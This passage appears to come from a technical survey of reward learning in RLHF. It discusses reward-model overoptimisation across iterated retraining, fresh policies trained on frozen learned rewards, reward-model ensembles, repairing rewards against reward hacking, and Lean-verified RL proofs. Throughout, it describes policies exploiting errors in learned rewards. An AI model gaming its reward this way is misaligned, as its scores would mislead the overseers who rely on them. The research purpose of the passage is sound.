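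In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) extended the method to four rounds of retraining. A 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled the answers of a 410-million-parameter policy, and the learned reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters. In the first round, the reward from the 7-billion-parameter model collapsed once the divergence passed about 200 nats (KL divergence measured with natural logarithms). By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

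The best results came from training the reward model on all past comparisons and restarting the policy from the original supervised model in every round. Both choices match Wu and colleagues' algorithm, which uses all past labels and a fixed reference policy. When training continued from the latest policy, a policy that over-optimised in the second round did not recover, and its average reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. This fits the concern about a moving reference policy, but the experiment also changed where training started, so it can't separate the two effects.

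The KL penalty did little to prevent the collapse. Its weight was 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 nats reduced the reward by only 0.02. If rewards span a range of 1, the factor exp(2/τ) in the regret bounds is exp(20,000) when τ equals this weight. That number has more than 8,000 digits, so the theorem's bound is meaningless for such a run.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) discusses when to collect new labels as one of the problems of training the reward model and policy together. If developers wait too long, the policy produces answers that the reward model scores unreliably. If they refit too often, they waste labels. KL divergence can help with this decision, but no single value is safe in every case, as the example of heavy-tailed errors showed.

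### Training a fresh policy on the finished reward

A policy can do well even if a new policy trained on the final reward model would not. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this by freezing the learned reward, training a new policy on it from scratch, and scoring both policies with the true reward.

Their main task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated robot learns to run. They trained the original policy for between 1 million and 8 million steps but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each training length, they learned ten reward functions and trained five new policies on each. Training the original policy for longer improved it but made the new policies worse.

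The comparisons may explain this. With 8 million steps, most comparisons were between clips of good running, whereas with 1 million they covered the whole range from bad to good. A new policy starts with random movements, so it needs a reward that distinguishes bad behaviour from slightly less bad behaviour. The original policy had got through this stage using earlier versions of the reward model. The 8-million-step data cover the original policy's later behaviour but not the path a new policy must take.

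A second task had two rooms, with reward for staying in the inner one. The original policies rarely visited the outer room, so the reward model had little data there and sometimes gave it a high reward by mistake. Some new policies then earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models removed these failures, because the models rarely made the same mistake. The original policies performed about the same with one reward model or five, so testing only them would not have revealed the problem.

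Both tasks are simple, and the labels were synthetic. A later study, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), ran the same kind of test on rewards it had corrected using preferences. In a simulated pandemic, new policies trained well, and longer training helped. In a blood-glucose task, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during reward learning. The study recommends using the same number of steps in both stages. That may avoid the failure, but the reward still doesn't capture the task if it works only for a limited training time.

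A reward that ranks behaviour correctly can also fail this test if its low variance makes learning too slow. Training another new policy on the true reward, if it is available, helps distinguish a bad reward from a task that is hard to learn.

### Proofs checked by computer

An audit normally assumes that the proof is correct. A proof assistant such as Lean can check every step, and researchers have begun using such tools for reinforcement learning. In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) used Lean to verify that Q-learning and linear temporal-difference learning (a method of estimating a policy's value) converge with probability one. The proofs allow data from successive states of one trajectory, but assume that the agent observes the reward directly.

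Zhang used a theorem about random quantities that decrease on average, because arguments based on differential equations were not easy to formalise with Lean's mathematical library. Borkar's two-timescale theorem relies on such arguments, so it would be harder to verify in Lean.

*Accelerated Dopant Screening in Oxide Semiconductors via Multi-Fidelity Contextual Bandits* (2026) includes a proof that comes closer to covering learned rewards. It gives a regret bound of order d√(T log T) for an optimistic algorithm that estimates a linear reward with d features while choosing actions. Lean checked the derivation, but the code assumes 12 standard results about matrices without proof.

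*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) uses Lean to prove that, under stated conditions, a reward model learned from preferences ranks outcomes consistently. For example, if it ranks a above b and b above c, it ranks a above c. Any reward function that assigns each outcome a single number has this property, even if it is inaccurate, so the result does not show that the learned reward converges to r*.

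No published Lean proof appears to cover a reward model and a policy that are trained together.
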